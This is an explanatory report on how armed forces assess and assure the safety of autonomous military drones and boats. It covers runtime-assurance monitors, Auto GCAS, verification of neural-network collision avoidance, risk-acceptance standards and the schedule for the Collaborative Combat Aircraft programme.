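Most of the known failures of autonomous vehicles in military tests look fairly ordinary. An autopilot had the wrong value for weight, a lost-link procedure did not work, and boats and their software failed to communicate correctly. These are integration faults, which arise where one component depends on another for data or commands. Engineers know how to look for them, and many will appear in ground tests, in simulation with the real software, or in the first months of operation. This is a good reason to fund routine checks before trying to prepare for situations that nobody has imagined.

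Rare and strange failures may still contribute substantially to the total risk. Common faults appear first, so they dominate the early record of any new machine, even one that also has many rare faults. The sample is also tiny. Even if the YFQ-42A, the Fire Scout and the two boat accidents were a random sample of all such failures, and all four had ordinary causes, up to 53 per cent of failures could still have other causes, at 95 per cent confidence.

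The publicly known accidents are not a random sample. A crash near an airport or an unmanned helicopter approaching Washington is hard to keep quiet, while a drone that misidentifies a truck on a closed range may leave no public trace. Accounts of the causes often come from the manufacturer or from unnamed officials. A short statement can identify the faulty component without explaining why earlier tests missed it, which is what another developer would most like to know.

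Public statistics have also become less useful for judging any one type of drone. In its 2025 article on the Mediterranean crash, Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force had last updated its public figures for Reaper flight mishaps in 2021. The Air Force Safety Center still counted unmanned mishaps, but did not break its totals down by type of drone. The older counts also differ. The magazine calculated an average of 7.2 Class A Reaper mishaps a year between fiscal 2015 and 2021, while the Safety Center's own table averages about 5.4. If a new autonomous aircraft were included in the same total as more than 200 Reapers, its record would be almost impossible to pick out.

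Autonomous fleets will also take a long time to build a record of comparable size. The Air Force's drones had nine mishaps in fiscal 2023, at a rate of 3.40 per 100,000 hours, which implies that they flew about 265,000 hours that year. A hundred autonomous combat drones, each flying 400 hours a year, would need more than six years to fly that many hours, and their software would probably go through several versions in that time.

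## Can safeguards in the vehicle make up for failures that testing misses?

Engineers can accept that a drone's main software will sometimes make a dangerous choice and add a simpler system to keep that choice from causing a crash. This approach, called runtime assurance, lets them act without waiting for a long accident record. A monitor checks the vehicle many times a second, and a trusted backup controller takes over when the main software is about to break a safety limit. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response.

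### How runtime assurance works

A monitor that waits until the vehicle breaks a limit will act too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will prevent the collision. The monitor therefore has to check whether a safe recovery is still possible. One common version repeats four steps:

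1. Estimate the vehicle's position, speed and attitude.
2. Predict where the vehicle will be a moment later if it obeys the main software's latest command.
3. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that point.
4. Pass the command on if the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a state that the vehicle can safely hold. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller.

For a truck, the safe end state is usually a halt. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so it might circle at a safe height.

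If the vehicle has a working recovery at the start, it will always have one, however bad the main software is, because the monitor only allows commands that preserve one. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the backup controller without understanding the neural network, and they don't have to repeat this when the network changes. An update still restarts the count of failure-free hours for the main software, but not for an unchanged monitor.

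The guarantee holds only if the real vehicle behaves like the simulated one. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to errors as the recovery gets longer. Engineers can allow for such errors by simulating a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to be safe, but the monitor will then intervene earlier and more often.

The designers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the main software. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the main software may repeat the same command, and the vehicle will alternate between diving and pulling up. A "latched" design prevents this by keeping the backup controller in control until a further condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

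### An altitude floor

Suppose a drone must stay above a certain height and is descending towards it at 100 metres a second. Its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up with an upward acceleration of 30 metres per second squared. The height it loses before it stops descending is

v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres

If the monitor and controls take half a second to respond, the drone loses another 50 metres, so the monitor must trigger the pull-up at least 217 metres above the floor. The drone's altitude estimate might also be 30 metres too high and its terrain map 20 metres too low. Allowing for both errors raises the trigger height to 267 metres.

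This margin does not cover an error in the software's figures for the drone's performance. If the drone is heavier than its software calculates and can manage only 20 metres per second squared, a pull-up that starts at 267 metres will take it through the floor at about 36 metres a second. The YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 had an error of this kind in its autopilot, and a monitor using the same wrong figures might have predicted a recovery that the aircraft could not fly.

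Errors in horizontal position matter too, because the drone may look up the wrong part of the terrain map. After ten minutes without satellite navigation, its position estimate might be wrong by 180 metres. On a hillside that rises one metre for every two metres of distance, the ground could then be up to 90 metres higher than the map reading. Raising the trigger to 357 metres would cover the error, but the monitor would then interrupt many safe descents.

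### Control barrier functions

Switching suddenly from the main software to a full pull-up can be rough on the vehicle. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a formula, usually written h, that measures how much room the vehicle has left. For the altitude floor, ignoring delays and errors, h is the spare height left after a full pull-up:

h = height above the floor − v² / 2a

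The controller then lets h shrink by no more than a fixed fraction k per second:

dh/dt ≥ −kh

The limit on how fast h can shrink gets stricter as h gets smaller, so h never falls below zero. For a drone descending at speed v, this rule requires an upward acceleration of at least a(1 − kh/v). The table gives the requirement at 100 metres a second, with k set to 0.5 per second.

| Height above the floor | Spare height (h) | Least upward acceleration |
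|---|---|---|
| 367 m | 200 m | none |
| 317 m | 150 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 267 m | 100 m | 15 m/s² |
| 217 m | 50 m | 22.5 m/s² |
| 167 m | 0 m | 30 m/s² |

At each instant, the controller picks the permitted command closest to the one the main software issued. If the main software is already pulling up hard enough, the controller leaves its command unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method gives smoother corrections than switching but usually needs more computing power. It also requires a suitable formula for h, which is easy to find for height above flat ground and much harder for an aircraft turning among hills and other traffic.

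### How much a monitor can reduce the failure rate

Suppose a drone's main software gives a command that would cause a crash once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup controller fail to prevent one in 100 of those crashes. The drone will then crash about once in 100,000 hours. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300,000 flight hours without a crash. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 flight hours without a dangerous command and 300 staged emergencies without a failed recovery. Confidence would be 95 per cent in each of these two results and at least 90 per cent in both together.

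The saving depends on the monitor failing independently of the main software. If 5 per cent of the dangerous commands come from a navigation error that also misleads the monitor, the drone will crash about once in 17,000 hours, almost six times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The staged emergencies also have to resemble the ones that the main software will cause. A new version of that software may send the drone into situations where recovery is harder, even if the monitor is unchanged.

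A monitor can only enforce limits that engineers can define and sensors can measure, such as limits on height, speed and distance. No simple measurement shows whether a drone has mistaken a fishing boat for a warship. If mission software makes such an error once in 10,000 hours, even a perfect ground-avoidance monitor will not change that rate. The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the monitor itself needs verification.

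Monitors can conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to both hit a hill and leave its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft would avoid the hill but might then cross the boundary. A single system that accounts for both dangers at once could find a better path, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

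A version of runtime assurance already protects fighter pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for him to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

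Auto GCAS compares a possible recovery path with a digital map of the terrain and starts the recovery at the last moment. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli business said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*).

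These are real emergencies that would probably have killed people, so they are strong evidence that the system is worth having, but weaker evidence about how often it fails. Even if Auto GCAS had worked in every emergency so far, 12 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it works in at least 78 per cent of emergencies. To calculate a success rate, analysts would also need to know how many crashes it should have prevented but did not.

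According to Air Combat Command, flight tests that ended in autumn 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the zero-failure rule, that implies a failure rate below about one in 560 under the test conditions. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flyable aircraft colliding with the ground and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these collisions. The 98 per cent figure is an estimate of the system's potential and was not measured in service.

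The pilot sometimes helps with the recovery. Popular Science describes two saves over Nevada in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and assisted. An uncrewed aircraft would have had to complete both recoveries by itself.

### False alarms and remaining gaps

The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. They had good reason to put non-interference ahead of preventing collisions, because one pilot told researchers during development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

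To find out which automatic pull-ups pilots would consider unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The team then set a limit of 1.5 seconds, and designers do not count a pull-up as a nuisance if it starts closer than that to the last possible moment. In the altitude example, 1.5 seconds of descent is 150 metres. The margins for altitude, map and position errors add up to 140 metres, almost the whole allowance. The 1.5-second limit is a design criterion, so it does not measure how often false alarms happen in service.

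An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard who could be annoyed by unnecessary pull-ups or killed in a crash, so its designers could choose a different balance between preventing the two. But an unnecessary pull-up can still ruin an attack or send the drone into the path of another aircraft.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2017 the laboratory flight-tested a system designed to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions. It could not field the system without a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions, and an enemy might jam such a link.

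Auto GCAS can also protect only the aircraft that have it. Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026, before it had begun installing the system in its fleet. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash (Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026)). If so, it is doubtful that Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft, since the system also depends on working computers.

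The requirement to do no harm creates a more serious gap for autonomous aircraft. Auto GCAS must not act if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty attitude reading, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. In a crewed fighter, the pilot can still try to avoid the ground when Auto GCAS doesn't act. If a drone's monitor switches itself off when its data look doubtful, only the main software is left, and it may be using the same data.

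Emergencies and sensor failures can also happen together. An F-16 crashed in Michigan on a dark, cloudy night in December 2020, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that he had become disoriented and failed to recover, and that degraded satellite tracking had contributed substantially. He had been trying to fix the navigation problem shortly before the crash. The accident shows how a navigation failure can help cause an emergency in which a pilot would need a system like Auto GCAS, which also uses satellite navigation, though it is not evidence about Auto GCAS itself.

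### Learned software in fighter aircraft

Human pilots have been the backup controller in most publicly reported tests of air-combat software built with machine learning. The Air Force and DARPA modified an F-16, called the X-62A, so that software could fly it. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023 and flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The software had learned to fight through billions of simulations.

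Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations contained no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so engineers added such limits before the live flights. These limits covered only a danger that engineers already knew about. DARPA (2023) also reported some differences between early flights and simulation, though no major problems.

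Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect its software without relying on the software itself. They never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the software daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code during the tests. The pilots made such rapid changes safer to try, but the 21 flights reveal little about the reliability of any one version. Even if the software had stayed the same and the pilots had never taken over, the flights would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that pilots would need to do so on fewer than about one flight in seven.

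A pilot also may not have time to intervene. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have collided in 1.1 seconds on a direct course. No pilot could reliably notice a bad turn, reach the switch and steer away in that time, so the test team had to rely on rules that kept the aircraft apart. The program manager told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely. The results of the dogfights are classified.

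The next programme, VENOM, uses six modified F-16s, which can collect flight hours much faster than one aircraft. Software began flying them in July 2026, with pilots monitoring it from the cockpit (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). According to Stars and Stripes (2026), a pilot handled the take-off and was ready to take control at any time.

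Evidence about automatic backups on uncrewed aircraft is less developed. Hobbs and colleagues cite experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones that choose among three or more escape manoeuvres. They also cite a published industry standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. The standard helps engineers design and check these systems, but only tests can show how often a recovery works on a particular drone.

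### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. It can rule out rare failures within that range, which no finite number of tests can do when the inputs are continuous. Researchers have applied it most often to ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early prototype replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft and recommends a turn or reports no conflict.

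The networks are hard to check because each has 300 units that act as switches. A unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. With every switch fixed, the network is a simple linear formula, but 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that settles most of these combinations without examining each one.

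One of their rules was that the advice must never be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is flying towards the drone from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying faster than about 960 feet a second. They proved that 42 of the networks obey this rule for every combination of inputs in that range. But aircraft closing at those speeds would meet in less than a second, so the proof does not show that the networks would have given useful advice earlier. Reluplex found inputs that broke some of the other rules, and it ran out of time on at least one.

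Newer verification programs can prove or disprove most of the ACAS Xu rules in seconds, and can check image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. For large networks, however, they usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer. Nobody can yet write a mathematical rule that covers every picture of a person lying in a road, so nobody can prove that a network will recognise them all.

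Proofs about single pieces of advice also do not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, but still found encounters that ended in a collision. The system was an early prototype, and verification is useful for finding such cases before anyone relies on a system.

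A proof about a network also does not cover a sensor that reports the wrong position. If an intruder is 500 metres away but the radar reports it at 20 kilometres, a verified network may output "clear of conflict", which is correct for the position it received. Verification is therefore most useful for the simple parts of a vehicle, such as a monitor's switching logic, where engineers can fully specify both the rule and the range of inputs.

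### Safeguards in war

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the vehicle must not cross. It works only if the vehicle knows where it is and turns in time. A drone flying at 200 metres a second in a 45-degree bank turns in a circle with a radius of about 4 kilometres, so it must begin turning at least that far from the fence. If its position estimate drifts by 2 kilometres an hour without satellite navigation, the safe margin grows to 6 kilometres after one hour. In a corridor 20 kilometres wide and fenced on both sides, that leaves 8 kilometres to fly in after one hour and none after three.

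An enemy who sends false satellite signals can do more damage. The drone may cross the fence while its computed position is still inside, or turn back from a boundary it has not reached. If the monitor and the main software use the same false position, they will make the same mistake. A monitor with its own sensors is harder to mislead. A radar altimeter, for example, measures height above the ground directly, although its radio signal could help an enemy detect the drone.

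Lost-link procedures also need a working position estimate, and they give the enemy a way to influence the mission. A drone that flies straight home whenever it loses contact can lead an enemy with radar to its base. Designers can send it to a distant meeting point first, but this uses more fuel. They can also make it wait before turning back. Suppose a drone loses its link six times on a mission, and one loss in ten lasts more than a minute. With a one-minute wait, it still has a 47 per cent chance of abandoning the mission. A longer wait lowers that chance but lets the drone travel further without supervision, 12 kilometres for each minute at 200 metres a second. The procedure can also fail, as it did in 2010 when a Fire Scout strayed towards Washington.

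Flight termination deliberately ends a flight, for example by cutting the engine or forcing the aircraft into a dive. It makes sense on a test range, where the ground is empty and losing the drone is better than letting it leave. But a drone that loses power at 10,000 metres while flying at 200 metres a second could travel about 9 kilometres before it hits the ground, even without gliding (ignoring air resistance). Over a town, termination may be more dangerous than letting the drone fly on.

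An enemy can jam a drone's termination command, or send a fake one to destroy the drone. Encryption makes the command much harder to fake but does not stop jamming. To guard against runaway flights, designers could have the drone terminate itself when it stops receiving a signal, but an enemy could then bring down a whole squadron with a jammer.

Unlike the other safeguards, human takeover can deal with situations that no designer listed. It needs a communications link, enough time and an attentive supervisor. If a remote operator takes two seconds to react and the link adds another second, the descending drone in the altitude example will lose 300 metres before it begins to pull up, compared with 50 metres under the automatic monitor. Takeover therefore works better for slow problems, such as a blocked landing site, than for imminent collisions.

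One person may also supervise many vehicles. If 20 drones each need five minutes of help every two hours, the supervisor is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, and most requests will have to wait. If a jammer affects all 20 at once, they will need 100 minutes of help in total, and the jamming may prevent the supervisor from contacting any of them.

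## How do armed forces decide that an autonomous vehicle is safe enough to field?

No safeguard removes all the risk from an autonomous vehicle, so someone has to accept what remains. In the US military, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce the worst. An airworthiness authority decides whether and where an aircraft may fly, and operational testers report how well it does its job. A named official then formally accepts the remaining risk. This process works better for machines whose parts wear out at measurable rates than for software that chooses its own actions.

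### From hazard to signature

MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard, requires a programme to record every hazard its engineers can identify over the vehicle's whole life, including transport and maintenance. This breadth is useful for autonomous vehicles. A drone boat's review, for example, should include towing, because a Navy drone boat capsized its support boat during a tow in 2025.

The engineers then try to reduce each hazard, starting with the most effective measures. For example, a drone might start to taxi while its ground crew is loading missiles. If a tractor always tows the drone on the ground and the engine can't start there, the hazard disappears. If that isn't possible, designers could limit the taxiing speed, or add a switch that cuts power while the weapons bay is open. A warning siren is less effective, and a rule telling the crew to stand clear is the least effective.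 The standard advises against relying on rules and training alone for a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone.

Before anyone exposes people or equipment to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk. In established Pentagon practice, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior executive serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official high ones. For serious and high risks, a representative of equal rank must also agree on behalf of the future users or, in a test, the command whose people and equipment are at risk. The standard does not require a comparable representative for civilians under the flight path.

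One vehicle may need several risk acceptances, because a risk that is tolerable in a test over empty desert may not be tolerable in service. U.S. Air Force rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs wind tunnels and engine test cells, let the commander accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the complex, but the complex must notify two outside safety offices within five working days and review the hazard every year.

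### The severity and probability grid

Engineers rate each hazard by combining the severity of the possible mishap with its probability.

| Probability in the life of one vehicle | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
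| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: practically never | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

In the 2012 text, the financial threshold is $10 million for a catastrophic mishap, $1 million for a critical one and $100,000 for a marginal one.

The standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, but how strict that is depends on whether it applies to a drone's whole life or to each flight hour. For a drone that flies 4,000 hours before it retires, the lifetime definition requires a failure rate below one in 4 billion hours, which is four times stricter than the usual target for an airliner's most critical equipment. The hourly definition allows a failure once in just over a million hours, which gives each drone about a 0.4 per cent chance of one during its life. The same drone can therefore receive different probability ratings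 under the two definitions. Programmes must document which definition they use, and anyone reading a rating needs to check it.

The grid also rates hazards one at a time, which hides the combined risk of many rare ones. A drone with 10,000 hazards, each causing a failure once in 10 million hours, will fail about four times in a 4,000-hour life. Yet each hazard has only a 0.04 per cent chance of causing a failure in that time, which an analyst could reasonably call remote. Splitting a hazard into narrower causes can also move each cause to a lower-probability row without making the drone any safer.

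### Why software does not fit the grid

For software, the standard largely does not rely on estimates of failure probability, which it calls "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible mishap with the amount of control the software has. The highest category of control, "autonomous", covers software that operates hazardous equipment with no planned way for anything else to detect an error and step in safely.

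The result is an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly the programme must check the software. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they leave any of this work unfinished, the programme manager must either pay to complete it or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

An independent monitor makes little difference to this workload. If a software error could kill someone, the index is 1 whether or not a monitor has time to intervene. The index falls to 2 only if the vehicle has several independent protections against each hazard, and even then the programme may skip only the analysis of the code.

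The index measures effort, so two programs can both complete every task even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other. Code analysis also reveals less about a neural network than about ordinary software, because the network's behavior depends on learned numbers that engineers cannot read like written rules. Completing the tasks is worthwhile because it finds faults, but it does not justify moving a rare failure from "remote" to "improbable".

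### The same drone over a desert and a town

The danger to people on the ground depends on where the vehicle crashes as well as how often. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × lethal area × people per unit of area

The lethal area is the ground on which a crash would kill anyone present. If a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and has a lethal area of 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), the expected deaths over land with 10 people per square kilometre are 0.0001 × 0.001 × 10 per flight hour, or one death per million flight hours. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the rate is 300 times higher.

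| People per km² | Expected deaths per flight hour | Expected deaths per year, 100 drones flying 400 hours each | Crash rate that would limit deaths to one per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 33,000 | 1.2 | 1 in 300,000 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 12 | 1 in 3 million hours |

Choosing the route can therefore do far more than testing to keep the drone within the limit. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the drone meets the limit takes about 30,000 flight hours without a crash if it will fly over sparsely populated land, and about 9 million if it will fly over the town. If the drone spends 1 per cent of its time over the town and the rest over sparsely populated land, that 1 per cent accounts for three quarters of the expected deaths.

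The estimate assumes that the drone crashes along its planned route, but a navigation failure can both cause a crash and carry the drone off course. If every planned route avoids the town but one crash in ten happens over it for this reason, expected deaths rise about 31-fold. The estimate can also be too high, because buildings shelter many people from a light aircraft.

The formula also leaves out weapons. If a drone fires at the wrong vehicle, the number of deaths depends on who is inside, and keeping the drone away from towns may not help.

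### Permission to fly, and evidence that it works

An airworthiness approval covers a particular version of an aircraft, used within stated limits. The authority that grants it can restrict a new drone to an empty range, which is often the quickest way to make a poorly understood crash rate tolerable. Because the approval concerns whether the aircraft can take off, fly and land safely, it is weak evidence about mission autonomy, which operational testers have to examine separately.

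The Department of Defense's rules for that testing are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. Developers of a learned component may use three sets of data to train, tune and check it. Testers must keep a separate set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three, so a network cannot pass just by memorizing examples. The testers' set must also include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

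This protection weakens with repeated use. If a company submits 20 unacceptable versions of its software, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Developers can also learn from each rejection what the hidden data contain. The manual suggests, but does not require, that the hidden set grow over time. That would help if testers added new examples faster than developers worked out the old ones.

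The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced methods, which the department intends to add once test procedures mature. Programs for air combat are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, so the manual excludes some of the software that most needs testing. A drone that uses such software is still subject to operational tests, but testers have no settled procedure for the software itself. It is unclear whether the manual was still in force in December 2026.

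In 2023, a National Academies committee similarly found that the Air Force was at an early stage in testing AI-enabled systems and lacked a standard, repeatable process for it. The committee recommended putting a senior officer or civilian in charge of the effort and continuing to test systems after they enter service.

Testing a system after fielding requires someone to keep monitoring it. The manual requires a monitoring plan, but projects may not always follow this in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).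 Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300.

### Extra rules for autonomous weapons

A drone that selects and attacks targets by itself also falls under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in November 2012 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that they be tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart for these decisions and a working group to help programmes through them, but no major new limits.

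Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends partly on how its users intend to operate it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A combat drone that always waits for a pilot to authorise its shots would normally avoid the review. A later software update or change of doctrine could let it fire without waiting, even if the aircraft stayed the same, and the earlier tests would have covered only its use with a pilot's authorisation.

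The directive may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As of early December, there were no news reports of a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the danger to its own troops and allies if the revision speeds up fielding or shortens testing. He also worried about the short time allowed for the rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

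### Assurance cases

Flight hours, simulations, proofs and inspections each cover part of the risk, so officials need a way to combine them. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends but does not require assurance cases for this purpose. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For the drone over sparsely populated land, the main claim might be that it will cause less than one death per million flight hours on a named route. That claim depends on the drone crashing less than once in 10,000 hours, staying on the route, and flying over land with no more than 10 people per square kilometre. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as flight records, tests with false satellite signals and census data. Writing the argument down helps a reviewer see where it is weakest. For example, if the only evidence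 that the drone stays on its route comes from flights with working satellite navigation, the safety case does not support flying it where those signals are jammed.

An assurance case can reach a doubtful conclusion even when each of its claims is well supported. If the conclusion depends on ten claims all being true and engineers are 95 per cent sure of each, they can be only about 60 per cent sure of all ten, assuming that the doubts are independent. To be 95 per cent sure of all ten, they would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each. Assurance cases rarely include this calculation, partly because nobody can justify a number for a claim such as "the hazard list is complete".

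ISO 21448, a civilian standard for road vehicles, mainly helps engineers find hazards. It sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk meets a limit that the developer has justified. UL 4600, another civilian standard for road vehicles, first published in 2020, mainly covers the argument that a vehicle is safe. Developers of vehicles that drive without human supervision must set out this argument in a safety case, address long lists of possible oversights, submit the case to independent assessment and keep measuring whether its assumptions hold on the road. For example, if the case assumes that cars always stop for school buses, a single violation should prompt the developer to re-examine it.

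Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets an acceptable number of deaths, and neither is enough on its own to show that a military vehicle is safe. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, but armed forces have to expect them. UL 4600's method of argument is easier to apply to military vehicles, but an armed force would have to add claims about weapons, jamming and capture.

Britain has long experience with this approach in military aviation, including a serious failure. A Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Britain then set up an independent Military Aviation Authority and made named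 senior officers personally responsible for risk to life. They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The Nimrod aircraft's decades of flying misled the people who wrote its safety case. A new autonomous drone has no such record, but its developers have the same incentive to look only for evidence that it is safe. A reviewer who tries to prove the safety case wrong is therefore as important as the safety case itself.

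### Production before the evidence is in

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, through which the US Air Force is buying drones to fly beside crewed fighters, shows how these decisions work under time pressure. The service committed to production before either of the two aircraft it chose had fired a weapon in flight. It awarded development and production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026, about two months after an autopilot error caused a General Atomics YFQ-42A to crash. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July, and the YFQ-42A did so in November (Indian Defense News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*, 2026). The first formation flight came in late October (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

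These trials show that the drones can do what their designers intended at least once. A single successful launch shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that more than one launch in 20 would succeed. The YFQ-42A's November test also used a digital target, so it did not show that the aircraft could find a real one (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Shield AI, whose software flew the formation, did not disclose the number or types of aircraft involved (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*).

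Both types of drone were due to join a large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the exercise as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. It should expose misunderstandings between people and drones that a controlled trial would not.

The programme's first argument for moving quickly is that the Air Force would rather accept risk in testing than in operations. Production also takes years, so waiting for complete evidence before starting it would leave the service without aircraft for years after the design had been tested. Many software faults can be fixed across the fleet after delivery, so early production is less risky than it would be if the doubts were about the design of the wing.

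The current schedule is already tight. The Air Force wants more than 150 first-generation aircraft before the end of the decade and a fleet of 1,000 by 2032, half of them ready for combat. General Atomics is building its drones partly with its own money while the government develops its funding plans (General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026)).

If 150 aircraft each flew 300 hours a year, they would log 45,000 hours annually. They could reach 30,000 crash-free hours in eight months, enough to support the illustrative limit for flights over sparsely populated land. The 9 million hours needed for flights over towns would take 200 years. A reasonable plan would therefore add new routes and tasks gradually as the evidence accumulates. If the Air Force stores most of the drones to save money, it will gather this evidence more slowly.

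### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth has made a broader argument for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, Military Times reports. An air force can accept more acquisition risk by flying prototypes hard and losing some of them in tests, which gives it more evidence. It can also do so by reducing independent testing, but then it has less evidence and shifts the risk to the troops who use the weapon.

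In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but that still left about 3.8 programmes per position, up from 2.1. The loss of contractors makes the true increase larger.

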